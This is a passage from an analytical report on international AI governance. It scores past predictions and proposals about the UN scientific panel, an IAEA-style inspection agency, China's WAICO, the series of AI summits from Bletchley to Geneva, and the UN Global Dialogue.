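| Budget | A trust fund, mainly from governments, under a budget that member states approve | Existing UN resources and voluntary contributions, which must be public |
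| Working groups | Three standing groups, on physical science, impacts and mitigation | Set up as the panel needs them |
| Timing | A full cycle of five to seven years | An annual report, with shorter briefs between |
| Relation to policy | Relevant but not prescriptive | Relevant but not prescriptive, and non-military only |

The most important difference is that governments approve the climate panel's summary sentence by sentence. Once a government has agreed to the summary, it will find the findings hard to disown in later negotiations. But approval takes a long time, and it may make the summary less accurate because governments may bargain over the wording. Pouget and colleagues mention accusations that the climate panel has made overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise. Such a slow process would suit AI badly, because the models studied at the start would be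 obsolete by the time governments approved the summary.

Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation, funded the first report. The resolution asked the UN Secretariat to support the panel within its existing resources, and the panel's staff acknowledge that the panel could not have done its work without the donors. This dependence makes the panel vulnerable if any of the four loses interest.

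Staying "non-prescriptive" is also harder than the mandate suggests. The panel writes in its preliminary report that existing forums for discussion between AI developers, governments and scientists are partial and "more sustained processes are needed". It calls a UN-based platform "one promising option". Both remarks are cautious, but a government that opposes a larger UN role could reasonably read them as advice. On the climate panel, governments could have disputed such sentences before publication.

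### Can a panel be independent and politically accepted?

The dispute over the UN panel's design began before the panel existed. In August 2024, Pouget and colleagues argued that no one body could bring about worldwide scientific agreement on the risks of AI. To satisfy every government, a report has to cover many subjects and give officials a role in the drafting, which takes years. Keeping up with the technology requires a small, expert group that can work without waiting for officials. Pouget and colleagues therefore recommended that the UN produce a broad report over several years, with governments closely involved, and that independent scientists elsewhere write an annual report on the risks of advanced AI.

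They also warned against having scientists alone write the UN's report, because such a report might dilute the material on risk and still lack the political acceptance that only government involvement could bring. A year later, the UN chose a design close to the one they had warned against.

Tony Oweke, who took part in the talks for the bloc of developing countries, writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that his bloc wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and to have more say in nominating experts. He says rich countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. After the membership vote, the European Union's speaker told the Assembly that independence would be essential to the panel's legitimacy, and Britain's delegate said much the same.

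The rich countries largely won, but the resolution makes some concessions. Guterres had to give due consideration to governments' nominations and balance the panel by region and sex. The co-chairs may hear governments' views in the Assembly up to twice a year. Governments can therefore suggest members and comment on the work, but they cannot change what the panel writes.

Companies could also put pressure on the panel. Oweke counts four members whose main job is at a large American technology company. The resolution requires members to disclose conflicts of interest, and as UN experts they promise not to take instructions from any government or other source. Disclosure helps readers judge a member's position but does not remove the conflict. Excluding industry would also weaken the panel, because much of the knowledge about the newest models is inside the companies.

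Governments also tried to limit the influence of the UN's own agencies. According to Oweke, they did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat and preferred to draw on staff from across the UN. That office coordinates the secretariat anyway. As a safeguard, the people who help edit the reports answer to the panel on content.

Oweke writes that governments could not agree on rules of procedure during the negotiations, so the resolution does not specify how the panel should make them. Member states decide the climate panel's rules. Britain's delegate urged the new panel's members to agree how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish what they agreed. Without public rules, a government that dislikes a finding can more easily claim that the process was unfair.

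Guterres described the panel as "fully independent" when he introduced the report in July (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai praised the report as non-politicised and as showing a high degree of scientific consensus across countries. This is mild evidence that an independent text can be acceptable in China, though a university does not speak for the Chinese government.

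The American objection is harder to answer with a better design. The delegate denied that the UN should have any role in the matter, rather than complaining of biased scientists or weak procedures, so line-by-line approval by governments would not have answered her objection. It might even have strengthened the objection by giving other states more control over the text. The White House had raised a similar fear of regulation against the Global Partnership in 2019, but dropped it once membership could be presented as solidarity among democracies. Support for the UN panel can't be presented that way because the panel has Chinese and Russian members.

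There are now two reports, roughly as Pouget and colleagues recommended, but scientists control both. The reports are not fully independent, because Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and the UN panel's report cites the International AI Safety Report several times. Agreement between them on a risk therefore doesn't amount to two separate confirmations.

### The marks

To meet its stated goal, the French and Canadian proposal had to produce a standing body of experts that would issue reports and assessments on the whole field of AI, serve as a global reference point and start by the end of August 2019. These requirements come from the mandate of December 2018 and the announcement of May 2019. The sponsors never said which countries "global" required. We use the most demanding reading, as for the Hiroshima target, which is that experts should come from every region, including both the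 United States and China.

| Test | Global Partnership on AI | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | ½: a standing body, but no regular assessment of the field | ½: a regular assessment, but only of general-purpose AI and its risks | 1: a standing panel with a broad annual report |
| Membership | ½: China absent | ½: a few dozen countries, mostly rich | 1: all regions, with American and Chinese experts |
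| Powers | 1: advice | 1: advice | 1: advice |
| Date | ½: ten months late | 0: nearly five years late | 0: more than six years late |
| Total | 2½ | 2 | 3 |

Two of the membership marks are debatable. The Global Partnership would get a full mark, raising its total to 3, if the criterion covered only the participants named in May 2019, all of whom joined. The UN panel would drop to a half mark, and a total of 2½, if a global reference point needs the support of governments as well as the presence of their scientists. All three outcomes fell short of the target, but the UN panel did so mainly because it came late. The sponsors were broadly right about the kind of body governments would accept, but they expected governments to accept it far sooner than they did.

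Some other statements have to be excluded because they are too vague to score. Chivot predicted in her headline that the proposal would "only set back" global cooperation, but she gave no date and no way to measure a setback. Pouget and colleagues doubted that the UN could copy the climate panel, which they thought "may be too ambitious". The UN did not copy it, but the word "may" made their forecast consistent with either outcome.

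The same paper contains one prediction that can be scored. On 27 August 2024, Pouget and colleagues wrote that early signs suggested the Global Digital Compact would include a scientific panel when governments adopted it that September. The adopted Compact did include one, so the prediction gets full marks for form and date and is not scored on the other two tests. The forecast was easy because adoption was less than four weeks away and the drafts already included the panel.

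The General Assembly set its own target in resolution 79/325. The panel was to present an annual report at the Global Dialogue, which would meet in Geneva in 2026. The panel had the membership and powers that the Assembly had specified, and it published its report five days before the Dialogue opened. The report was only preliminary, so the panel scores half a point for form and 3½ in total. The panel was created after a long delay, but its members met their first deadline within four months of first convening.

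Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (September 2025) judged that the panel and the Global Dialogue looked likely to be "mostly powerless" in practice, with obstacles including a shortage of money and rivalry between the United States and China. The resolution had already limited both to reports and discussion, so this was hardly a forecast about their formal powers. One annual cycle is too short to show whether governments will change their policies because of what the panel writes. The General Assembly can decide whether to continue the panel at a review during its 2027–28 session, which would be a sensible time to assess the prediction.

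## An inspection agency for AI like the nuclear agency

The UN General Assembly could appoint a scientific panel over American objections because the panel has no power over anyone. An inspection agency, however, would need the consent of each state where its staff examined companies' systems or visited their data centres. Calls for such an agency multiplied in the spring of 2023.

### What people asked for in 2023

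The most detailed of these calls came on 22 May from three OpenAI leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. Their *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) said that "we are likely to eventually need something like an IAEA" for projects to build superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human level. An international authority would oversee any project above a certain threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, limit deployment and set levels of security. It might also back a yearly limit on the growth of AI capabilities. Weaker models would be exempt, and each country would decide what an AI may say.

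The essay says an agency will likely be needed, but it gives no date and doesn't estimate the chance that governments would create one, so it is a call for an agency rather than a forecast. The three did suggest that companies would first adopt parts of the regime voluntarily and that individual countries would then impose them.

On 12 June, Guterres told reporters that he "would be favorable to the idea" of an agency inspired by the IAEA and that he intended to create an advisory body to prepare the options, according to China Daily's *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body* (2023). The idea does not appear in his prepared text, the *Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity* (2023). Other outlets reported stronger support. Inquirer Business' *UN chief backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency* (2023) reported that he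 backed a proposal by AI executives, and Organiser's *UN chief backs proposal of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency* (2023) reported that he endorsed it.

In July Guterres addressed the Security Council's first debate on AI and was vaguer about the kind of body he wanted. The *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* welcomed calls from some governments for a new UN entity and named as models three bodies that do very different work: the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the climate panel. The entity would administer any monitoring that governments agreed on, gather expertise for governments that lacked it and support research. Guterres also proposed a 2026 deadline for negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons, but he set no deadline for the entity.

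The British government's interest became public in early June, when NDTV, citing The Times, reported that Downing Street was considering a global AI authority in London modelled on the IAEA. It would oversee threats from AI, which could mean anything from research to inspections. The Wilson Center's *Sunak Meets with Biden* listed the watchdog as one part of a plan that the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was taking to Washington, along with an international research body and an autumn summit. The summit took place at Bletchley Park that November.

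Anne Bouverot, who was in charge of France's AI summit, wanted it to launch a World AI Organisation that would set binding standards for AI systems and their auditing, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). The summit met in Paris in February 2025.

### Designs for an agency

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, who included Yoshua Bengio and staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, listed eight functions that international bodies might perform. They divided these among four possible organisations instead of assigning them all to one agency. A commission would build scientific consensus, and a research project would work on safety. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop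 or buy advanced AI for countries that companies serve poorly.

Ho and colleagues describe kinds of monitoring that differ in how intrusive they are. The least intrusive is self-reporting, as under the Paris climate agreement. ICAO goes further and checks whether each country has adopted good rules, and in some cases whether it enforces them. IAEA-style inspection of large data centres would be the most intrusive. Ho and colleagues write that some observers have asked whether such inspection might be necessary, but they do not recommend it outright. They warn that the more intrusive monitoring is, the harder governments will find it to agree on.

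They also suggested ways to make states join. Countries already bar flights from places that lack ICAO certification, and they could similarly refuse AI products from countries without the new organisation's approval. States that joined could also get access to computing power or to the Collaborative's models. But sharing powerful models more widely would make them easier to misuse.

Belfield, by contrast, would put standards, inspection and benefit-sharing in one International AI Agency, because the IAEA both promotes and controls nuclear technology. The agency would monitor particular companies and data centres. He also discusses a rival design by Trager and colleagues, which would certify whole jurisdictions, as ICAO does.

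Belfield's agency would grow in five phases. National AI safety institutes would test new models, then pool their methods, and governments would agree common safeguards at the AI summits. Monitoring would begin with a simple check on whether companies had published what they promised. Later, auditors could monitor remotely, for example by sending a cryptographic puzzle to a randomly chosen chip. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run, and the auditor would not need to see the content of the work. Visits to data centres would come last. To encourage countries to take part, members would sell the most advanced AI chips only to those that complied.

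Belfield expected all this to take "years or decades". The IAEA did not have its model inspection agreement until the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding. He also thought the agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China. Such an agency would be easier to found, but it could not reassure its members about what Chinese developers were doing.

### Three objections to the nuclear model

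Belfield answers three criticisms of the comparison with the IAEA. One is that such an agency needs the leading states to agree on the danger, and that they agreed about nuclear technology in 1957 but do not agree about AI. He replies that they already agree to a remarkable degree that advanced AI could threaten national security, and that tests of new models will provide evidence on the remaining disagreements.

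Since he wrote, the UN panel's first report has added to that evidence, but the United States objects to any UN role in the field, and better evidence of danger doesn't address that objection. Hatz describes an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both stood to gain from stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. If they are right, an agency depends more on countries having interests in common than on their agreeing about the science.

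Another criticism is that inspectors can count and weigh uranium, but AI is intangible software. Guterres similarly told the Security Council that AI tools can move around the world and leave very little trace. Belfield answers that even if the finished model is intangible, the equipment that produces it is physical. He estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations to train, and that by 2030 a leading model could take 10,000 times as many. Training it would require tens of millions of advanced chips and five gigawatts of power, as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce. Many steps in making the chips involve only one to three companies, whereas the nuclear goods that exporting countries control have between six and 59 manufacturers each.

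The reply is convincing for the largest training runs, but less so for what happens afterwards. A thief can copy a trained model, which is impossible with nuclear material. Chips are also harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, according to Sastry and colleagues, cited in Hatz's review. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that only a giant company could train today would cost a thousandth as much in six years, and its developer might train it in a data centre too small for inspectors to notice. Belfield accepts that his case would weaken if developers found much more efficient methods or spread their training across many sites. Inspection might therefore give governments control over each new level of capability for some years, but not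 permanently.

The bluntest criticism is that the IAEA itself failed. Belfield attributes this view to Watson, who responded to OpenAI's proposal in a 2023 article for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. Belfield replies that most assessments find the agency remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and monitoring for breaches. Iran's case partly supports both views, since the agency established the breach but could not make Iran comply. OpenAI proposed an authority that could directly restrict a model's deployment, which is more power than the IAEA has, so even a perfectly working copy of the IAEA would not meet its request.

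Inspections also threaten trade secrets. Belfield notes that this is why the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention. He suggests that inspectors visit only the largest data centres and check randomly chosen racks for tampering with the monitoring hardware.

### Why the UN's advisers did not recommend an agency

The terms of reference for Guterres's advisory body required it to consider the functions, form and timing of a new agency. *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, a 2023 UN University working paper, argued against a technical regulator because the UN had little capacity to oversee the most advanced models and the companies that built them were mostly American. It recommended that any UN institution concentrate on building norms and consensus.

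The body's 39 members largely took that course. In their final report, published in September 2024, they wrote that the case for an agency with powers of reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement "has not been made thus far". They also found that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. They wanted steps the UN could realistically take within a year, so they proposed a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to support the scientific panel and the other bodies they recommended.

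They wrote that the nuclear comparison had clear limits, because nuclear weapons are expensive to build and hard to hide, and AI weapons would probably be neither. But they did not rule out an agency in the future. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy and a member of the body, told reporters that "it's not saying that we would never need something like that", according to ABC News' *UN experts urge United Nations to lay foundations for global governance*. Guterres, the best-known supporter of an agency, expressed full support for the recommendations even though they did not include one.

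The report named some developments that might justify reopening the question: the prospect of uncontrollable AI systems, the deployment of systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, and signs of superintelligence. The UN panel's findings on loss of control suggest that the prospect of uncontrollable systems is much less remote now than in 2024. But the advisers wrote only that thresholds "could include" these developments, and they left any decision to governments. They also warned that any response might come too late if it waited for a threat to emerge.

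### The organisation founded in Shanghai

China made the next large proposal in July 2025, when Premier Li Qiang announced a plan for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at a conference in Shanghai, where it would provisionally have its headquarters, according to Fudan University. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more soon joined. The members are mainly from Asia, Africa and Latin America, with some from Europe, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), so the United States is not among them.

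WAICO is outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026), although Guterres attended the signing. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative that President Xi Jinping proposed in 2023. The agreement commits WAICO to promoting international cooperation and keeping AI beneficial, safe and fair. Xinhua's two accounts don't mention inspectors, audits or a duty to open data centres. In August, SESEC reported that WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance.

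The IAEA offers help with nuclear energy in return for guarantees against military use, but WAICO, as Xinhua describes it, requires no comparable guarantee. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. A government can accept such help without admitting inspectors, which may partly explain why China could found the organisation within a year of proposing it.

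Other bodies perform parts of the work that Ho and colleagues described:

| Function | Place in Ho and colleagues' design | A partial equivalent by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting safety standards | Governance Organization | The G7's voluntary code for developers |
| Monitoring compliance | Governance Organization, possibly | Companies' own reports to the OECD, which does not verify them |
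| Inspecting systems and data centres | A question they leave open | Tests by national AI safety institutes, under agreements with developers |
| Sharing access and benefits | Frontier AI Collaborative | WAICO's aims and China's training places |

The entries for monitoring and inspection both depend on the developers' cooperation, whereas OpenAI's leaders had wanted an authority that could require it.

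### The marks for an agency

An international authority would meet OpenAI's call only if it covered every project above the threshold, including those in the United States and China, and had the powers the essay lists. An agency would need at least some regulatory powers to match Guterres's remarks in June 2023, because ABC News gives those powers as a feature of the IAEA model he suggested. A new UN entity would match his July speech if it were open to all countries, gathered expertise and ran agreed monitoring. It could resemble the climate panel. The table compares each call with the closest outcome. A dash means the speaker set no requirement.

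| Call | Closest outcome | Form | Membership | Powers | Date | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's leaders, May 2023 | WAICO | ½ | ½ | 0 | – | 1 out of 3 |
| Guterres, June 2023 | UN scientific panel | ½ | – | 0 | – | ½ out of 2 |
| Guterres, July 2023 | UN scientific panel | 1 | 1 | ½ | – | 2½ out of 3 |
| China, July 2025 | WAICO | 1 | – | – | – | 1 out of 1 |

Guterres scores far better for July than for June, though he spoke on the same subject only weeks apart, because by July he had widened his request so much that a scientific panel could satisfy most of it. China's full mark covers only the founding of WAICO, which has hardly begun its work. The half mark for form in OpenAI's row is generous, because WAICO resembles the proposed authority only in being an international organisation for AI.

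The London and French ideas have no marks because their wording comes from second-hand accounts. WAICO is the closest match to the French proposal, but China founded it 17 months after the Paris summit, and Xinhua mentions no binding standards in its accounts of it.

In the statements quoted here, none of the people who asked for an inspection agency in 2023 predicted that governments would create one. OpenAI's leaders predicted that one would be needed, Guterres said he would favour one, and British officials were considering one. None of them gave odds. Ho and colleagues wrote about what might be useful under certain conditions. Belfield came closest to a prediction, with his "years or decades" and his expectation that China would be left out, but he set no deadline that could prove him wrong. The outcome fell well short of what these people asked for, but that is no evidence that they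 over-predicted.

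## A regular series of AI summits and the UN Global Dialogue

A summit is much easier to set up than an inspection agency because it needs only a host and willing participants. Britain announced the first AI summit in June 2023 and held it at Bletchley Park about five months later, on 1 and 2 November.

### What observers expected of Bletchley

That summer the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, held a small workshop on what the summit could achieve. In *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, Garfinkel and Heim list the participants' ideas, which included a joint statement by governments, promises from AI companies, plans for new institutions and an agreement to hold annual safety summits. At a minimum, governments could jointly acknowledge that extreme risks were a global priority. Several participants thought the summit might be the only chance to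 include China, which is not a member of the OECD or the G7 and might reject principles that Western states had drafted without it. One disagreed, arguing that a Chinese delegation could make the meeting less productive. These were proposals, and no participant is on record as predicting the result.

The British government cautiously predicted that China would attend the summit. On 26 October the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, said that Beijing had accepted its invitation and "we do expect them to come", but that he would wait to see who turned up, according to LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* (2023). The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said the same day that he could not be 100% certain, according to The Independent's *UK will wait and see if China attends AI summit, says Sunak* (2023). The invitation was controversial in Sunak's party. His predecessor,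 Liz Truss, had written to ask him to reconsider it, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023).

Expectations of a joint text were low. Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) said the summit would not deliver a new international regulatory framework. It suggested judging the event partly by whether another AI power, or a country with little AI capacity, agreed to host the next one. Chinese observers quoted in Global Times (2023) doubted that the meeting would achieve much because they thought its agenda was exclusive. Krasodomski, an expert, was more hopeful and told The National (2023) that a call for an international body on AI safety would be "a pretty positive outcome".

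China attended the UK AI Safety Summit, where its vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, shared the opening stage with the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. Both countries were among the 29 signatories of the Bletchley Declaration, which affirmed the risks of AI and promised cooperation in dealing with them. The summit was due to reconvene in South Korea after six months and in France after a year, according to Henshall (2023), in *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*.

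Opinions of the result depended on what people had wanted. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called it "a major diplomatic achievement". The blog post *On the UK Summit* also judged the event well worth having, but complained that negotiators had softened the language on the gravest dangers and that the declaration neglected existential risk. Forecasters on Metaculus had considered whether the participants would promise anything substantial on safety, and the question, *Will top institutions participating in the UK’s global AI Safety Summit*, resolved as No. The summit had easily met the workshop's lower baseline of a shared acknowledgement of risk.

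### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit in Seoul in May 2024, on schedule. Governments there announced a network of AI safety institutes, and leading AI companies pledged to publish safety frameworks by the next summit. In such a framework, a company explains which severe risks it tests for and what it will do if a model proves too dangerous.

France held the third meeting, the AI Action Summit, in Paris in February 2025, three months later than the schedule from Bletchley had implied. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports 61 signatories to the Paris declaration, which called for AI development that is safe, ethical, open and inclusive. It names China, France, Germany and India among them, but not the United States or Britain. The summit did not launch the World AI Organisation that Anne Bouverot, its French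 organiser, had wanted.

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The hosts shifted the emphasis from frontier risks to what AI could do for economic growth, social inclusion and sustainability. Only one of the seven pillars of the New Delhi Declaration concerns secure and trusted systems. Others cover science, skills development and access to AI resources, according to *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026).

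Many headlines reported 88 signatory countries. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, gave a more exact count of 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit*. A few days later, Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) reported that the total had risen to 89 countries and the European Union. The United States, China and Britain all endorsed the text, which is not binding. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as big on investment but "thinner on binding commitments". Some guests had hoped for more, particularly a way to stop a handful of American and Chinese companies from taking most of the benefits of AI.

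### The next summit

The Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced at the New Delhi meeting that Geneva would host the 2027 summit. He said it would focus on international law and building commonly accepted global rules, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. The United Arab Emirates is to host the 2028 summit and will be a partner for the Geneva summit.

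The Swiss plans had become less specific by August 2026. The government chose the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and two priorities: AI as a source of prosperity for all, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) describes the aim as partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches that last beyond the event, and does not mention international law or common rules. Both could still return to the agenda, because the government has deliberately left the plan open to new developments.

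The summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 at the Palexpo conference centre in Geneva, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, is leading the preparations. The government estimates that the main event will cost about six million francs and says that sponsors will have no influence over the agenda.

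### What became of the promises made in Seoul

Britain and the United States had each announced a safety institute at Bletchley, and the Carnegie Endowment described these as the first two in a planned global network. Governments announced the network in Seoul, and its name and purpose have since changed. The American AI Safety Institute, which had agreements to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic, has gone through a similar change and is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Britain's institute is now the AI Security Institute.

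The American centre kept testing models under its new name. In May 2026 it announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. But its place in American policy is uncertain. An executive order signed in June set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a new model before release. The Treasury and two security agencies lead the scheme, while the centre's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has only a consultative role. Tanner and colleagues found it unclear whether the scheme would use the centre's evaluations.

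The company pledge is harder to assess. AI companies publish safety frameworks, but at a closed discussion in July 2026, summarised by Tanner and colleagues, experts complained that outsiders could see little of how laboratories manage risk beyond these frameworks and model cards (documents that describe a model and its tests). Some suggested deciding which further information companies should make public and which they should show only to evaluators. Assessing the pledge fairly would require checking each company's framework against the Paris deadline, as Wang and colleagues checked the White House commitments indicator by indicator. Even a perfect score would show only that companies had published their frameworks on time, since a company can publish one without following it.

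### Two expectations that are easily merged

People who hoped for a series of summits usually expected both that governments would keep meeting and that the meetings would stay focused on safety and lead to firmer commitments. The Centre for the Governance of AI's workshop combined these expectations when it suggested annual safety summits, but scoring them together will give a misleading result.

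An AI summit was held in each calendar year from 2023 to 2026, and Switzerland has set a date for 2027. The gap between summits has grown from six months to nine, then twelve and now sixteen. Safety has become less prominent, and the word appeared in the name of the first summit but not in those of Paris, New Delhi or Geneva.

| Expectation | Kind | Form | Membership | Powers | Date | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
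| China will attend Bletchley (Dowden, October 2023) | Prediction | – | 1 | – | 1 | 2 out of 2 |
| Bletchley will not deliver a regulatory framework (Chatham House, October 2023) | Prediction that a step will not happen | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 out of 3 (best possible) |
| The summits will continue every year, with the United States and China (workshop, 2023) | Call | 1 | 1 | – | 1 | 3 out of 3 |
| The summits will stay on safety and produce firm commitments (workshop, 2023) | Call | ½ | 1 | 0 | – | 1½ out of 3 |

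Both predictions were fairly easy because Dowden already had China's acceptance and Chatham House knew that Britain was not seeking a regulatory regime. The membership marks for both predictions are based on the New Delhi summit, where the United States and China both endorsed the declaration.

The last row scores 0 for powers on the assumption that a firm commitment is one that somebody can enforce or at least check. A more generous scorer could give ½, because the workshop also asked companies to adopt policies on scaling up their models and to share information with governments, and some have done both. That would raise the total to 2, still short of the request. Either way, that row's score should not be combined with the 3 out of 3 above it, because a series of purely ceremonial meetings could also have earned the 3.

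At least one observer had low expectations for safety at the Paris summit before it took place. A commenter on a small play-money market, *Will the AI Safety summit in France of 2025 weaken AI Safety commitments*, claimed inside knowledge that few safety-minded people had invitations and that the organisers were keeping safety out of their publicity. The claim comes from an unnamed source, so it is weak evidence about what the organisers did.

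### The Global Dialogue's mandate

While the summits moved towards development, the UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which had development as a central purpose from the beginning. The same resolution created the UN's scientific panel. The Dialogue is a platform for governments and others to discuss cooperation and share good practice. Its subjects include safety, human rights, open-source software and the lack of computing power in poor countries. Neither the Dialogue nor the panel may cover military uses of AI.

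The Global Dialogue meets once a year for at most two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary. The co-chairs of the second session must also consult governments and try to reach "common understandings on priority areas" for governing AI. The General Assembly will consider the result when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, and may then decide whether the Dialogue should continue. The present mandate covers only one more session, while the members of the scientific panel have three-year terms.

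Some people wanted more than discussion. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026*, published in January 2026 by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, proposed a roadmap with six outcomes, including a global framework for evaluating frontier AI and a declaration on AI and the integrity of information. The Center thought the work would take the first two sessions, and warned against spending the first on scripted national statements. One of the co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador, also spoke of producing tangible outcomes, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*.

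More than 1,500 written submissions arrived during six months of consultations. In them, governments put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that lack the skills, equipment and institutions to use and govern AI, while most other groups put safety first.

### The first session in Geneva

The session took place on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 UN members could attend, and 163 sent delegations, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Attendance estimates range from more than 3,000 people in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* to more than 4,200 in an account by three legal scholars.

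Guterres opened the meeting by calling for a global system of governance. He also proposed a pledge on child safety and asked that all AI data centres run on renewable energy by 2030. The European Union's speaker stressed the need for independent science and warned of a race to the bottom. The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. This was low-level representation at a meeting with more than 60 ministers, but after the United States voted against the panel in February, it was not certain to send even an adviser.

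The co-chairs released the Dialogue's written product, an 18-page summary, on 8 September. They found four areas of emerging convergence, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces: AI holds promise if governments weigh its benefits against its risks; closing divides in computing power, data and skills needs sustained investment; human rights, especially the protection of children, matter at every stage of an AI system's life; and no government, company or institution can govern AI alone. Few governments would object to any of these, and none had to sign them, because the summary is the co-chairs' own text. The co-chairs also noted that views still differed on the scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance.

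In *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholars Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Fleur Johns found less agreement in the statements that delegations had submitted. They looked for a shared understanding of the problem on which to base a discussion, but found none in human rights or in basic principles of governance. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay referred explicitly to international human rights law, but the main bloc of developing countries, Japan and Türkiye did not mention human rights at all. Delegations called for coordination but said very little about where governments should deal with threats to peace and security.

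The scholars thought that only access to AI technology, together with governments' ability to set conditions on it, could produce real commitments. Their reading fits the consultations, in which governments had ranked capacity-building first. It also casts some doubt on the co-chairs' third area of convergence, human rights as a basis for AI rules. Delegations that agreed on this would probably have mentioned it more often, although a government could leave it out of a short speech without rejecting it.

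In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions of civil society groups welcomed the meeting as a beginning but complained, among other things, that women and Indigenous peoples had too small a part and that other participants had few chances to talk directly with governments. At the July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, several experts were cautiously optimistic, and more than one described Geneva as the first real opportunity for governments of the Global South to shape the direction of AI governance. Others found the talks abstract and the way forward unclear.

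The session scores 4 out of 4 against the General Assembly's own target. It was the kind of meeting the resolution described, open to every member and limited to discussion, and it took place in the city and year the Assembly had set. As with the Hiroshima Process, the score is high because the Assembly asked for little. The Center on International Cooperation's six outcomes can't be scored yet, because its roadmap runs until the end of the second session.

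### Preparations for New York

The second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams and Jihoon Cha, the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, as co-chairs. They have about six months to find the common understandings that the resolution requires. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the review of the Global Digital Compact follows in September 2027. The paper recommends that the co-chairs use the scientific panel's findings to organise the consultations.

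The Dialogue's main advantage is that it treats all countries as formal equals, which gives it a legitimacy the G7 lacks. But the more countries have to agree, the less they are likely to agree on. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes the problem as getting beyond the lowest common denominator. The Geneva meeting avoided this problem by leaving the summary to two people, but the New York meeting can't, because its common understandings have to come from governments.

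### Rival or partner of the summits?

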